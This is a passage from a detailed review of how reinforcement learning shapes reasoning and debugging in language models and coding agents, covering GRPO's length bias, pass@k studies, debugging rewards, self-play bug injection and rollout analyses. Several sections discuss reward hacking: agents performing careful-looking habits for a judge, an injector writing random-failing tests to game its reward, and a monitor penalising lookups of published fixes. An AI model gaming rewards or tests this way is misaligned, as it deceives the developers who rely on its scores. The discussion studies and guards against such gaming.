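DeepSeek-R1-Zero's "aha moment" appeared during reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues tested whether its base model already produced self-reflective responses. They ran the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics questions, eight times each, with the prompt used for R1-Zero. To detect self-reflection, they combined a keyword search with GPT-4o-mini's judgement, because each method alone produced false alarms.

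The base model reflected on a fair number of the questions. In one answer, it interrupted a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training increased the habit, but the habit was there before the first reward. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their keyword list because it often appears without any real reflection. This makes the count of that word in DeepSeek's own report weaker evidence of reflection.

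They also tested whether answers that included reflection were more accurate. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, they sampled 100 answers and compared those with reflection to those without. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

This is weak evidence that reflection is useless. Even on a single question, a model may reflect mainly when its attempt is going badly, and those attempts are more likely to fail with or without reflection. Even if reflection rescued a fifth of them, answers with reflection could still be correct less often than answers without it. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection might have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it no longer helps afterwards.

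*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the effect of outcome rewards on reasoning depends on task difficulty. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, while the paper's two measures of reasoning quality rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper proposes that outcome rewards improve reasoning when the model can't succeed without it.

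### Why wrong answers grow longer

Longer deliberation has a possible cause in the arithmetic of GRPO. Liu and colleagues point out that the original algorithm averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token receives

weight = advantage / length of the answer

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 4,000, each token in the short answer gets −0.001 and each token in the long one gets −0.00025, a quarter of the penalty. Among correct answers, each token in a short one gets a larger share of the reward. Training therefore favours short correct answers and long wrong ones.

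The bias can teach a model to keep writing even when this doesn't help. Suppose that a model has gone wrong and will fail whatever it does next. It can stop at 1,000 tokens or write "wait" and continue to 4,000, with equal probability. By the formula for the push on a habit, the push towards continuing is

0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.00025 − (−0.001)) ≈ 0.00019

The push to continue is positive even though continuing never leads to a correct answer. If the attempt is going well, with an advantage of +1 whether the model continues or stops, the same sum gives −0.00019 and the model learns to stop sooner. Together, these effects would look to an observer like a sensible habit of thinking longer about harder problems.

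Liu and colleagues corrected the algorithm by dividing by a constant instead of each answer's length. They also removed the division by the group's standard deviation and called the result Dr. GRPO. In the example above, the two penalties become equal and the push disappears.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer under both the original algorithm and the corrected one as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under the original. On the test problems, the corrected version's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. The bias therefore caused only part of the growth. The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of dividing by length, because the correction changed two things.

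The bias also can't easily explain all of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length. On the MATH questions, wrong answers averaged about 1,040 characters for the base model and 8,200 for R1-Zero. Correct answers also grew about eightfold, from about 620 characters to 4,970, even though the bias favours shorter correct answers. Longer wrong answers may have led to longer correct ones because the same weights produce both. R1-Zero also solved harder questions, which need longer answers.

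*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different training method. A model that learned from both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than one that learned only from correct answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of training on right and wrong answers using the corrected algorithm and found the same pattern in performance, so the bias may affect length more than skill. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the correction to developers whose models write more and more without becoming more accurate.

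Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they inspected, including verl, the library Gandhi and colleagues used for their Countdown experiments. Some of the growth in the length of Qwen's answers in those experiments may therefore have come from the software. The difference between Qwen's and Llama's scores is harder to explain this way, because both models went through the same training.

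### Whether training finds anything new

All these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning works mostly with behavior the starting model already shows. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of the starting model however large k becomes.

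Trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, a starting model might solve one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training might then raise the first rate to 60% and lower the second to zero, perhaps because the model now always uses the approach that suits the first problem. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate would rise from 6% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each, the starting model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

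In mathematics, lucky guesses could inflate the results at high k, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is a much smaller concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The researchers found the same pattern there in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 832 steps on contest problems and in DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model.

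Trained models give less varied answers than the starting model, but raising the randomness of their output to match it didn't close the performance gap. The choice of training algorithm didn't explain the gap either, since six algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Demonstrations from a stronger model could evidently add something that these runs of reinforcement learning did not.

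This does not contradict Cursor's report that both the average and the best result from several attempts improved during Composer 2's training, because Yue and colleagues' trained models also did better with few attempts. The disagreement is only about what happens with far more attempts.

A common reply is that academic training runs are too small to settle where the habits come from. Gandhi and colleagues trained for 250 steps and Shao and colleagues for 300, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. In the Interconnects article, Lambert accepts that much of this research shows training bringing out abilities the models already had, but he expects larger runs to teach new behaviour. He points to how o3 searches, which he thinks nobody could easily have written down as examples. He also quotes Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, who argues that reinforcement learning taught programs to exceed human skill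 at Go and chess, and that nothing in the method prevents it from doing the same with language models.

The comparison with Go is encouraging but indirect, and Lambert concedes that nobody can be sure without training such models. More training steps alone may not be enough. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. The choice of tasks may matter more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is plausible in principle, because easier tasks could build the skills a model needs before it can solve any of the hard ones.

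For mathematics and short programs, there is much stronger evidence that outcome rewards amplify existing habits than that they create habits such as checking or backtracking in a model that had never shown them. Amplification can still involve real learning. In the Countdown experiments, the reward strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the model became far better at the game.

### From mathematics to coding agents

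The starting model probably matters for coding agents too. The agent that Du and colleagues studied already ran the test suite in most of its early rollouts, and clipping could have made this habit more common without any information from the hidden tests. Clipping would have done much less to make the agent reproduce the failure before editing, which it rarely did at the start. Their counts don't show how much of either increase came from useful rewards.

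The length bias could affect agents too, if their developers divide the penalty for a failed attempt by its length. An agent that can no longer fix a bug would then learn to keep taking steps, because the penalty per token is smaller in a longer failed attempt. Du and colleagues found more attempts in which the agent used up its budget repeating itself, but a harder search or a confused agent could also produce this result.

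Findings about the usefulness of checking are less likely to transfer to coding agents. A model that rereads its algebra has only its own reasoning and may repeat the same mistake, whereas an agent that runs a test gets output it didn't write, which can contradict its beliefs about the code. R1-Zero's reflection may therefore be weak evidence about the value of a reproduction script. Similarly, the Python that Qwen writes in its answers without running it is a poor model for a program that actually runs. Yue and colleagues name repeated interaction with an environment as one way that reinforcement learning might produce abilities the starting model lacks.

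Long tasks also make it harder to tell whether training amplified a habit or discovered a new one. Suppose that fixing a bug takes 20 good decisions in a row, and that the starting model makes each one half the time. It would complete the whole sequence about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a pass@256 test, which allows 256 attempts. If training raises each decision to 90%, the agent succeeds in 12% of attempts and would almost certainly pass. The agent appears to have gained a new ability, although training only made it more likely to make decisions that the starting model already made half the time.

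## Experiments that reward the habit as well as the result

Several groups have trained coding models with a reward for good debugging in addition to the reward for passing hidden tests, and most report that the models then solve more problems. This suggests that models don't learn everything useful about debugging from the test reward alone, at least in runs of this length. But the added reward usually brings other advantages, such as a training signal from bugs the model never fixes, information from the correct solution, or more computation. Any of these could raise the score without making the model a more careful debugger.

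### Ranking attempts that had the same result

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* introduces Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a method in which a model attempts each bug eight times and hidden tests sort the attempts into passes and failures. The same model then compares pairs of attempts that had the same result, picks the one with better debugging, and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong.

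When both rollouts failed, the judge looks for progress towards the real bug, useful evidence, sensible edits, and a failure the agent could have recovered from. When both passed, it favours a diagnosis based on evidence, a small fix aimed at the root cause, and care to avoid breaking other code. Its input includes the agent's commands, their outputs, and a few statistics, including the number of commands the agent ran after its last edit, but not the agent's reasoning. The judge is instructed to ignore style and confidence.

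A statistical model combines these comparisons into a score q for each rollout, between −1 and 1, relative to the other rollouts with the same result. Scores close to the average become 0. The reward is then

1 + a₁q for a pass, and a₀q for a failure

The constants a₀ and a₁ add up to less than 1, so the lowest reward for a pass (1 − a₁) is higher than the highest reward for a failure (a₀). In the main experiments, a₁ is 0 and a₀ is 0.15, so every pass gets a reward of 1 and failures get between −0.15 and 0.15.

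The optimiser subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the bonus small relative to the reward for passing. Suppose all eight rollouts fail, and one gets 0.15, another −0.15 and the rest 0. The rollout with 0.15 has an advantage of about 0.17, compared with 1 for a rollout that is the only one to pass. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so the two advantages would be much closer, at 2 and 2.65.

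The table shows the percentage of bugs solved after training with the test reward alone, and then with the bonus. SWE-bench-Live Lite is a set of 300 more recent bug reports.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 |

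The bonus helped in every case, but the gains were small. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation across three evaluations of the same trained model was between 0.5 and 1.7 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the 14B model with the bonus did better after 270 steps than the one without it did after 400. Judging added about 20% to the training time.

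In a control run, random bonuses of the same size did not help (30.9%), so the judge's rankings evidently contained useful information. Ranking only the failures gave 33.2%, only the passes 32.0%, and both 33.1%, so the benefit came mainly from telling better failures from worse ones. Rewarding tidier debugging among successful attempts added one point at most.

The agent fixed more bugs, but its measured habits hardly changed. In 1,500 rollouts from each version of the 14B model, the rate of testing after an edit rose from 0.301 to 0.311, and the rate of viewing a relevant file before the first edit rose from 0.733 to 0.748. If these rates are shares of rollouts and the samples are independent, the standard error of each difference is about 0.016 or 0.017, so both changes could be due to chance.

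Another reason to doubt that the bonus mainly rewarded habits is that the judge, unlike the agent, is given the human fix. The paper describes the fix as context for interpreting the agent's actions, and the judge is instructed to ignore superficial similarity to a known patch. But with access to the fix, the judge can easily identify a failed attempt that edited the right function, so the bonus may partly reward nearly correct results. The paper's ablations don't include a judge without the fix.

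Gains of this kind are also possible without rewarding any habit. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the reward for the final result but changed how training credits individual steps. At up to four points in a rollout, they tried an alternative action from the saved state, much as in the method Zhang describes, and credited the original action with the difference in the final reward. Qwen3-14B trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for ordinary outcome-only training and 39.1% for SWE-TRACE. SWE-TRACE adds a score from a separate model that judges the rollout against criteria written for each bug (*SWE-MILE*, 2026).

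The replays made training slower, but ordinary training given the same amount of time reached only 36.7%. The final results evidently contained useful information that ordinary training had not used. A gain from rewarding the process is therefore weak evidence that final results don't reflect good debugging, because the extra reward may only make it easier to tell which steps helped.

### Paying for tests that are right

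A more direct approach is to reward the tests that a model writes, as *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does for programming-contest problems. The model writes a program, writes test cases for it, sees the test results, and then revises the program, with up to three turns during training. The prompt requires testing, so the experiment measures how well the model tests rather than how often it chooses to.

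The model earns three kinds of reward:

- for the final program, five times the share of official tests it passes, plus or minus 1 for correct or incorrect formatting;
- for each revised program, the change in that share since the previous version;
- for each set of tests, the share that a known correct solution passes.

Checking the tests against a correct solution keeps the model from being rewarded for tests written to suit a faulty program, because the correct solution fails them. Jin and colleagues also worried that the model might write trivial programs to make testing easier. They therefore applied the reward for tests only to the turn in which the model wrote them, so it can't earn that reward by changing its program.

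A model could still copy one example from the problem statement as its only test and earn the full reward for it, even if the test catches no errors. To encourage more useful tests, Jin and colleagues also give each testing turn credit for any improvement in the next program.

The 2025 experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The conference version of *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mainly used DAPO-Qwen-32B, which had already been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

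| Model and benchmark | Single turn, outcome reward | Testing and revision, outcome reward | Testing and revision, added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 33.9 | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, LiveCodeBench V6 | 32.8 | 36.1 | 37.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, CodeContests | 21.0 | 27.4 | 30.4 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the model run tests and revise its program, with no separate reward for testing. The added rewards accounted for about an eighth of the total gain in the first row and about a third in the other two.

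The added rewards also made revision less likely to break correct programs. After outcome-only training, wrong tests still led to revisions that broke 1.3% of the initially correct programs on LiveCodeBench V6 and 2.4% on CodeContests. With the added rewards, revision broke none. The share of valid tests also rose during training, from about 50% to 88%.

Jin and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on programming problems alone, but long reasoning with reflection did not emerge. This was one reason they switched to a model already trained on mathematics. The result is a counterexample to reports that reflection appears during outcome-based training.

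*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied a reward for tests to real software projects. One agent reads the bug report and writes a test, much like a reproduction script, that must fail on the existing code. Another agent uses the test's output to repair the code but can't change the test. Both agents start from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Tao and colleagues used separate agents to write the patch and the test because a single agent can base both on the same misunderstanding. Separate agents are less likely to do this, but they can still misread the bug report in the same way.

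Before training, only 22.2% of the testing agent's attempts produced a test that failed on the original code and passed on the human fix. The same untrained repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without the testing agent's tests, 57.3% with them, and 65.3% with tests from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6.

This result helps explain how an outcome reward can fail to teach testing. The reward may discourage testing before the agent has learned to do it well. The effect may be smaller for an ordinary agent, which can rewrite or discard a bad test. The repair agent in Tao and colleagues' system can't change the test. It can submit a patch that fails, but the system automatically submits a patch as soon as it passes.

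The testing agent gets no reward unless its test fails on the original code and passes on the human fix. If the test does both, the reward is 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the test separates correct from incorrect patches in a set of up to eight. The reward is halved if the agent took over eight more turns than the shortest rollout for the same bug, which discourages unnecessary work.

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, a direct reward for testing worked only after the agent had learned from demonstrations. Imitating another model's rollouts raised the agent's rate of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. Without the imitation stage, the reward stayed low and fluctuated. The untrained agent often submitted unusable tests, so many groups of attempts contained no better one to reinforce.

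The choice of demonstrations also mattered. A version that imitated GPT-5.6's rollouts without seeing its reasoning started reinforcement learning at 35.4% and reached only 36.2%. The more successful version imitated DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its reasoning included. Because the two versions differed in both the teacher and whether they saw its reasoning, the comparison can't show which made the difference.

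Together, the trained agents solved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without tests. But the trained repair agent solved 68.3% without generated tests, so only 4.3 points came from adding tests and revision, and those steps used extra computation. A repair agent trained without test feedback gained less from the same tests, going from 68.7% to 70.3%, so learning to use the feedback probably helped as well.

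### One model plants the bugs and repairs them

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* adds a reward for a different skill. One model plays two roles, an injector that inserts bugs and a solver that repairs them. The injector explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and selects the ones that will define the bug. It then breaks the code and removes or weakens some tests to hide the bug. Instead of a written bug report, the solver receives the original versions of those tests as its description of the required behaviour. Its reward is +1 if all the selected tests pass after its repair and −1 otherwise.

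The injector's reward depends on s, the share of solver attempts that fix the bug:

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks;
- −α if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − (1 + α)s if s is between 0 and 1.

The reward is highest for bugs that are difficult but possible to fix. With α set to 0.8, a bug that one of eight attempts fixes gets a reward of 0.775, while one that four of eight fix gets 0.1. A bug that every attempt fixes, or none does, gets −0.8.

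The injector can't aim for an extremely low solve rate, because all eight attempts would then usually fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The final term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. The expected reward peaks at about 0.37 when p is about 26%, close to the paper's figure of around 20%. When p is 5%, the expected reward is about −0.28.

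Before a bug reaches the solver, a program checks that the selected tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail after the damage, and that the weakened tests hide some of those failures. Another check restores each damaged file separately and requires at least one failing test to pass as a result, which shows that the damage to that file contributed to the bug.

These checks don't guarantee that a bug is interesting. When the researchers only asked the injector to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver improved least. Instructions to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing these with instructions to undo selected changes from the project's history worked best. The prompt strongly influenced what the injector practised, even though the injector was also rewarded for difficulty.

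The grader restores the original test files before scoring, so the solver can't raise its reward by editing them. The researchers also delete the project's version history and start a new one, because the solver could otherwise look up the original code.

Over 150 training steps, self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the model did better than the same model trained on human-written bug reports and tests from the same projects. But training began with CWM-sft, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already learned from demonstrations, so the gains don't show that self-play could produce debugging habits without demonstrations.

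The results were almost as good when the researchers rewarded the injector only for passing the validity checks, so the reward for difficulty wasn't the main cause. The researchers suggest that a solve rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the injector what makes a bug difficult.

The model improved more when it practised both planting and repairing bugs than when it only repaired a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play. When trained only to plant bugs, it got worse. Planting bugs may have taught the model about tests, as the paper argues, or it may have helped mainly by supplying new bugs suited to the model's current ability. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and the paper doesn't report whether the model tested or investigated more when repairing bugs by the end of training.

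### When a paid habit becomes a performance

An agent that earns reward for careful debugging may learn only to look careful. For example, it could run harmless commands after its last edit if a judge treats them as a sign of verification. Behavioral Self-Rewarding limits this danger by requiring every pass to earn more than every failure, but this doesn't remove it.

Suppose that on a very hard bug, a showy approach always fails but gets the highest bonus for a failure, 0.15. A plain approach gets 1 when it passes and −0.15 when it fails. If it passes 10% of the time, its expected reward is 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.15 = −0.035, so training would favour the showy approach. The plain approach would have to pass more than about 26% of the time to earn more. The rule scores every passing rollout above every failing one, but training can still favour a habit that passes less often.

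This is a worst case, because it assumes the judge consistently prefers the showy approach. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* offers some evidence against this assumption. It compares the judge's choices with those of another model, Kimi K2.5, and reports an agreement score of around 0.6 to 0.7, which declined somewhat late in training. If this score measures only which rollout each judge preferred, random choices would score about 0.5, so the agreement is above chance but modest. The measured behaviour also doesn't suggest that the agent learned showy habits, since it ran only slightly more tests and repeated commands no more often.

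Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to revise its work may leave its first solution incomplete and rely on later feedback unless it gets an extra reward for immediate success. When their repair agent received the same reward for fixing a bug immediately as for fixing it after feedback, its first patches fixed 66.4% of bugs. Adding 0.5 to the reward for immediate success raised this to 68.3%, and the final score also rose, from 71.4% to 72.6%.

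Developers can also make the reward for good habits depend on the result. G-RA, a method described in *SWE-MILE*, rewards tool-use habits only when the final reward is above a threshold. This avoids rewarding neat but unsuccessful attempts, though the agent may still add unnecessary steps to successful ones. Other developers penalise bad habits instead. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a separate model monitors rollouts during training and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up a published fix, even if the patch passes.

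Rewarding tests for what they detect makes it harder for an agent to profit from testing for show, because a test that detects nothing earns no reward under Tao and colleagues' scheme. But the scheme requires a known correct solution during training. The self-play injector chooses its own tests, so it has more room to cheat. According to the self-play paper, a sufficiently clever injector could write a test that fails at random, and so set the solve rate to whatever earns the most reward. If the grader required consistent results, the injector could instead make the outcome depend on the exact text of the solver's code.

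The paper presents these as theoretical strategies, not as behaviour seen in its experiments. It recommends basing the bugs on a wide range of real projects, keeping the injector close to its original instructions, and ending the injector's training before it masters its reward.

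## What recorded runs of finished agents show

Few researchers can afford to train a coding agent, but many can study what finished agents did. Benchmark organisers publish thousands of rollouts, each with the agent's commands, their outputs and the hidden test results. Researchers label the steps and compare successful rollouts with failed ones. This can show whether a habit correlates with success, but it is harder to show that the habit contributed to it, mainly because agents behave differently on hard tasks than on easy ones.

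### How hard tasks distort the comparison

Suppose an agent works on 200 easy bugs and 200 hard ones, that it tests its patch more often when the bug is hard, and that testing raises the pass rate by ten percentage points on both kinds.

| | Passed with tests | Passed without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 45 of 50 (90%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Hard bugs | 60 of 150 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All bugs | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |

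Overall, the rollouts with tests pass 15 points less often, because three quarters of them are attempts at hard bugs. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that testing does harm. Comparing rollouts on the same task avoids this mistake.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* reports a real case of this reversal, though it involves rollout length, not testing. The study covers 9,374 rollouts by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed rollouts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful rollouts averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. All 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks and failed those tasks more often.

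Comparing rollouts within a task has its own weakness: each agent attempted each task only once, so the successful and failed rollouts come from different agents. If stronger agents are also more thorough, successful rollouts will be longer even if the extra steps achieve nothing. Ye and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing rollouts from the same checkpoint on the same task, but that requires each checkpoint to attempt a task more than once.

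### Reading first, and reproducing the fault

To label the steps, *Beyond Resolution Rates* uses text-matching rules that sort them into 13 types:

- three for finding code: viewing a whole file, reading part of one, and searching;
- four for editing: a clean edit, an edit that causes a syntax error, one that causes an import error, and a further edit to the same file;
- four for validation: a test run that passes, one with a failed test, one that crashes, and a reproduction script;
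- one for setting up the environment, and one for everything else.

Six of these types, three for edits and three for test runs, also record the result, so the labels distinguish a passing test run from a failing one. The label for a reproduction script doesn't indicate its quality, because the rule identifies these scripts mainly by a file name such as "reproduce" followed by a suffix.

Across the 19 agents, those with higher success rates tended to make their first edit later (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). They also tended to spend less of their first ten steps editing (−0.78) and more of the whole rollout on validation (0.50).

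The paper says that these patterns consistently distinguish success from failure, but the evidence is weaker than for length, because each agent is a single point in each correlation and the comparison within tasks covers only the number of steps. The agent built on Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while agents built on the much later Claude Opus 4.5 read for about nine steps first and solved nearly 80%. The later model may also understand code better, so the reading could explain little of the difference. An agent built on ByteDance's Doubao model solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. Unless the rules missed its tests, an agent could evidently score well on this benchmark with hardly any testing.

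In the six agents the paper examines most closely, these habits stayed much the same regardless of the size of the human fix. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation, and weak ones spent 12% to 19%. The paper concludes that agents apply a fixed strategy without adapting to the task, but the size of the fix is a poor measure of difficulty. In the paper's own results, 12 of the tasks that no agent solved needed at most ten changed lines in a single file. Rollouts are also longer on harder tasks, so an agent that spends a constant share of its steps on validation runs more checks on those tasks.

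*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on reproduction scripts in particular. It examines 2,000 rollouts by SWE-agent, of which only 167 succeeded. Grounded theory is a social science method in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of starting with a list. In this study, language models described episodes in each rollout, grouped the descriptions into categories, and continued until new batches added few new categories.

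In this account, successful rollouts built or found a runnable example of the failure, traced it to a specific part of the code, and only then made a targeted edit. Failed rollouts often contained broad rewrites, unchecked assumptions, or superficial tests that didn't reproduce the original fault. For the calendar bug, such a test might add one month to 15 January. It would pass both before and after the fix, so it wouldn't show whether the code handles 31 January correctly.

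Lu and colleagues also fitted a regression relating these categories to failure. The coefficient was −1.82 for building a minimal reproduction after exploring the code and +4.10 for a sweeping workaround. If these are changes in log-odds, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, building a reproduction is associated with odds of success about six times as high. But the regression used 396 rollouts and 68 features, fewer than six rollouts per feature, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

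The analysis doesn't adjust for task difficulty, so a habit could look more helpful than it is. A clearly described bug is easy to reproduce, and may be easy to fix for the same reason. But a bug that is easy to reproduce can still be hard to fix. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, two thirds of the 12 small tasks that no agent solved came with code to reproduce the problem, compared with about a quarter of 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved.

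Hindsight may also bias the labels, because a language model that has seen a rollout fail may be quicker to call the agent's tests superficial. Lu and colleagues partly checked for this by labelling only the first half of each rollout and training a classifier to predict failure from those labels. Given one failed and one successful rollout, the classifier would rank the failed one as riskier 70% to 77% of the time, depending on which language model did the labelling. The labels therefore help predict failure before the outcome is visible, though they may do so partly by reflecting how hard the task is.

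### Similar scores from different habits

In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) found that agents with the same success rate can work quite differently, which suggests that careful habits are not essential to success. Their collection contains 143,209 rollouts from 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings. A rule-based program sorts the actions into ten types, such as searching, editing and running tests. On a sample of 500 actions, it matched the consensus of six language models 82% of the time, but no human checked the labels.

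Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of configurations that shared a scaffold, used different models, and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. They measured six features of each workflow, including the number of test runs and the share of actions spent exploring. In 58 of the 60 pairs, at least three features clearly differed. To see how often this would happen by chance, they split repeated rollouts by the same configuration into two halves and compared the halves. These differed on at least three features less than 1% of the time.

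On one task, Claude Opus 5 took an average of 62.4 actions and ran tests 12.4 times, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 15.0 actions and ran tests 3.4 times. Each solved the task in all five attempts. Because both models always succeeded, this comparison can't show whether Opus 5's nine extra test runs helped. Opus 5 might have failed sometimes if it had tested less.

Equal success rates also don't show that testing is useless. In the earlier hypothetical example, checking raised a weaker agent's success rate from 50% to 59.5%. A stronger agent that never checked its patches but got 59.5% of them right at the first attempt would have the same success rate. Choosing pairs with equal scores tends to select cases like this, where one agent's testing makes up for its worse first patches. The paired configurations may also have solved different tasks, since Badertdinov and Golubev matched only their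 overall rates.

Counting actions can be misleading because an agent that takes fewer reading actions may have seen just as much code. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes requested up to 800 lines of a file in one command, while Opus 5 used many narrow searches.

Some habits change with the level of reasoning effort the user chooses. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at several effort levels.

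| Average per rollout | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Rollouts that reviewed the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |

At the highest setting, the agent read far more code and usually reviewed its own changes before finishing, but the increase in test runs could have been due to chance. Longer deliberation and more testing are therefore separate habits, at least in this agent. The model's weights were the same throughout, so additional training did not cause the increase in self-review. The figures don't establish whether the extra effort solved more tasks.

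The scaffold can also produce a habit. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that some have a built-in loop that generates a patch, tests it and repairs it. Logs from such a scaffold will contain a lot of testing even if the model itself isn't inclined to test. Rombaut points out that earlier log studies compared agents that differed in both model and scaffold, so differences in behaviour could have come from either or both.

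*Beyond Resolution Rates* offers a partial answer, because several of its agents share a model or a scaffold. Two agents with the same model both solved or both failed 71% to 93% of tasks. For agents with the same scaffold but different models, the range was 47% to 88%. The same model also took a similar number of validation steps per rollout in SWE-agent (18.2) and OpenHands (20.0), despite a 16-fold difference in the length of the instructions. But both sets of instructions call for testing and verification, so the similarity doesn't show that the model would test without being told to.

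### What the last check was worth

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents' tests were right and what the agents did when one failed, neither of which can be learned by counting test runs. The researchers gave ten agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 73 software features to build in a total of 263 stages. At each stage the agent received new requirements and extended its own earlier code, without learning whether that code had passed the hidden tests. Three language models labelled the agents' checks by majority vote. A researcher who labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels agreed with them in 89% to 97% of cases.

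In 74% of stages, the agent finished with its own last test passing. The table gives the share of stages that then passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The last column compares agents only on the same stage of the same task.

| The agent's own tests | All stages | Same task and stage |
|---|---|---|
| Last test passed | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| Last test failed | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Covered every stated requirement | 54.9% | 50.4% |
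| Covered only some requirements | 42.1% | 38.5% |

A passing self-test was barely informative. Tests that covered all the requirements made a larger difference, about 12 points. This gap hardly shrank in the comparison within tasks, so task difficulty doesn't explain it. The agent's ability might, because a stronger agent may write both better code and more complete tests. GPT-6 Astra covered every requirement in 83% of its stages, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed the fewest features, did so in 30%.

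The weak link between self-tests and hidden tests is probably due largely to misunderstandings that affect both the code and the test. Wang and colleagues looked at stages where the agent had no earlier failure to contend with, covered every requirement and passed its own test, yet still failed the hidden tests. In 34 of 60 such stages sampled, the written requirements explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet. In those cases, the agent had the information but misread it, and built both the feature and the test on that misreading.

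The 12 small tasks that no agent solved show the same problem in bug fixing. The best agents found the right file every time, and their patches passed their own tests. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution whenever a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent tried to stop the display code from changing the resolution, whereas the human fix was three lines that saved the original value. Testing the agent's approach would not have revealed that the agent was repairing the wrong part of the program.

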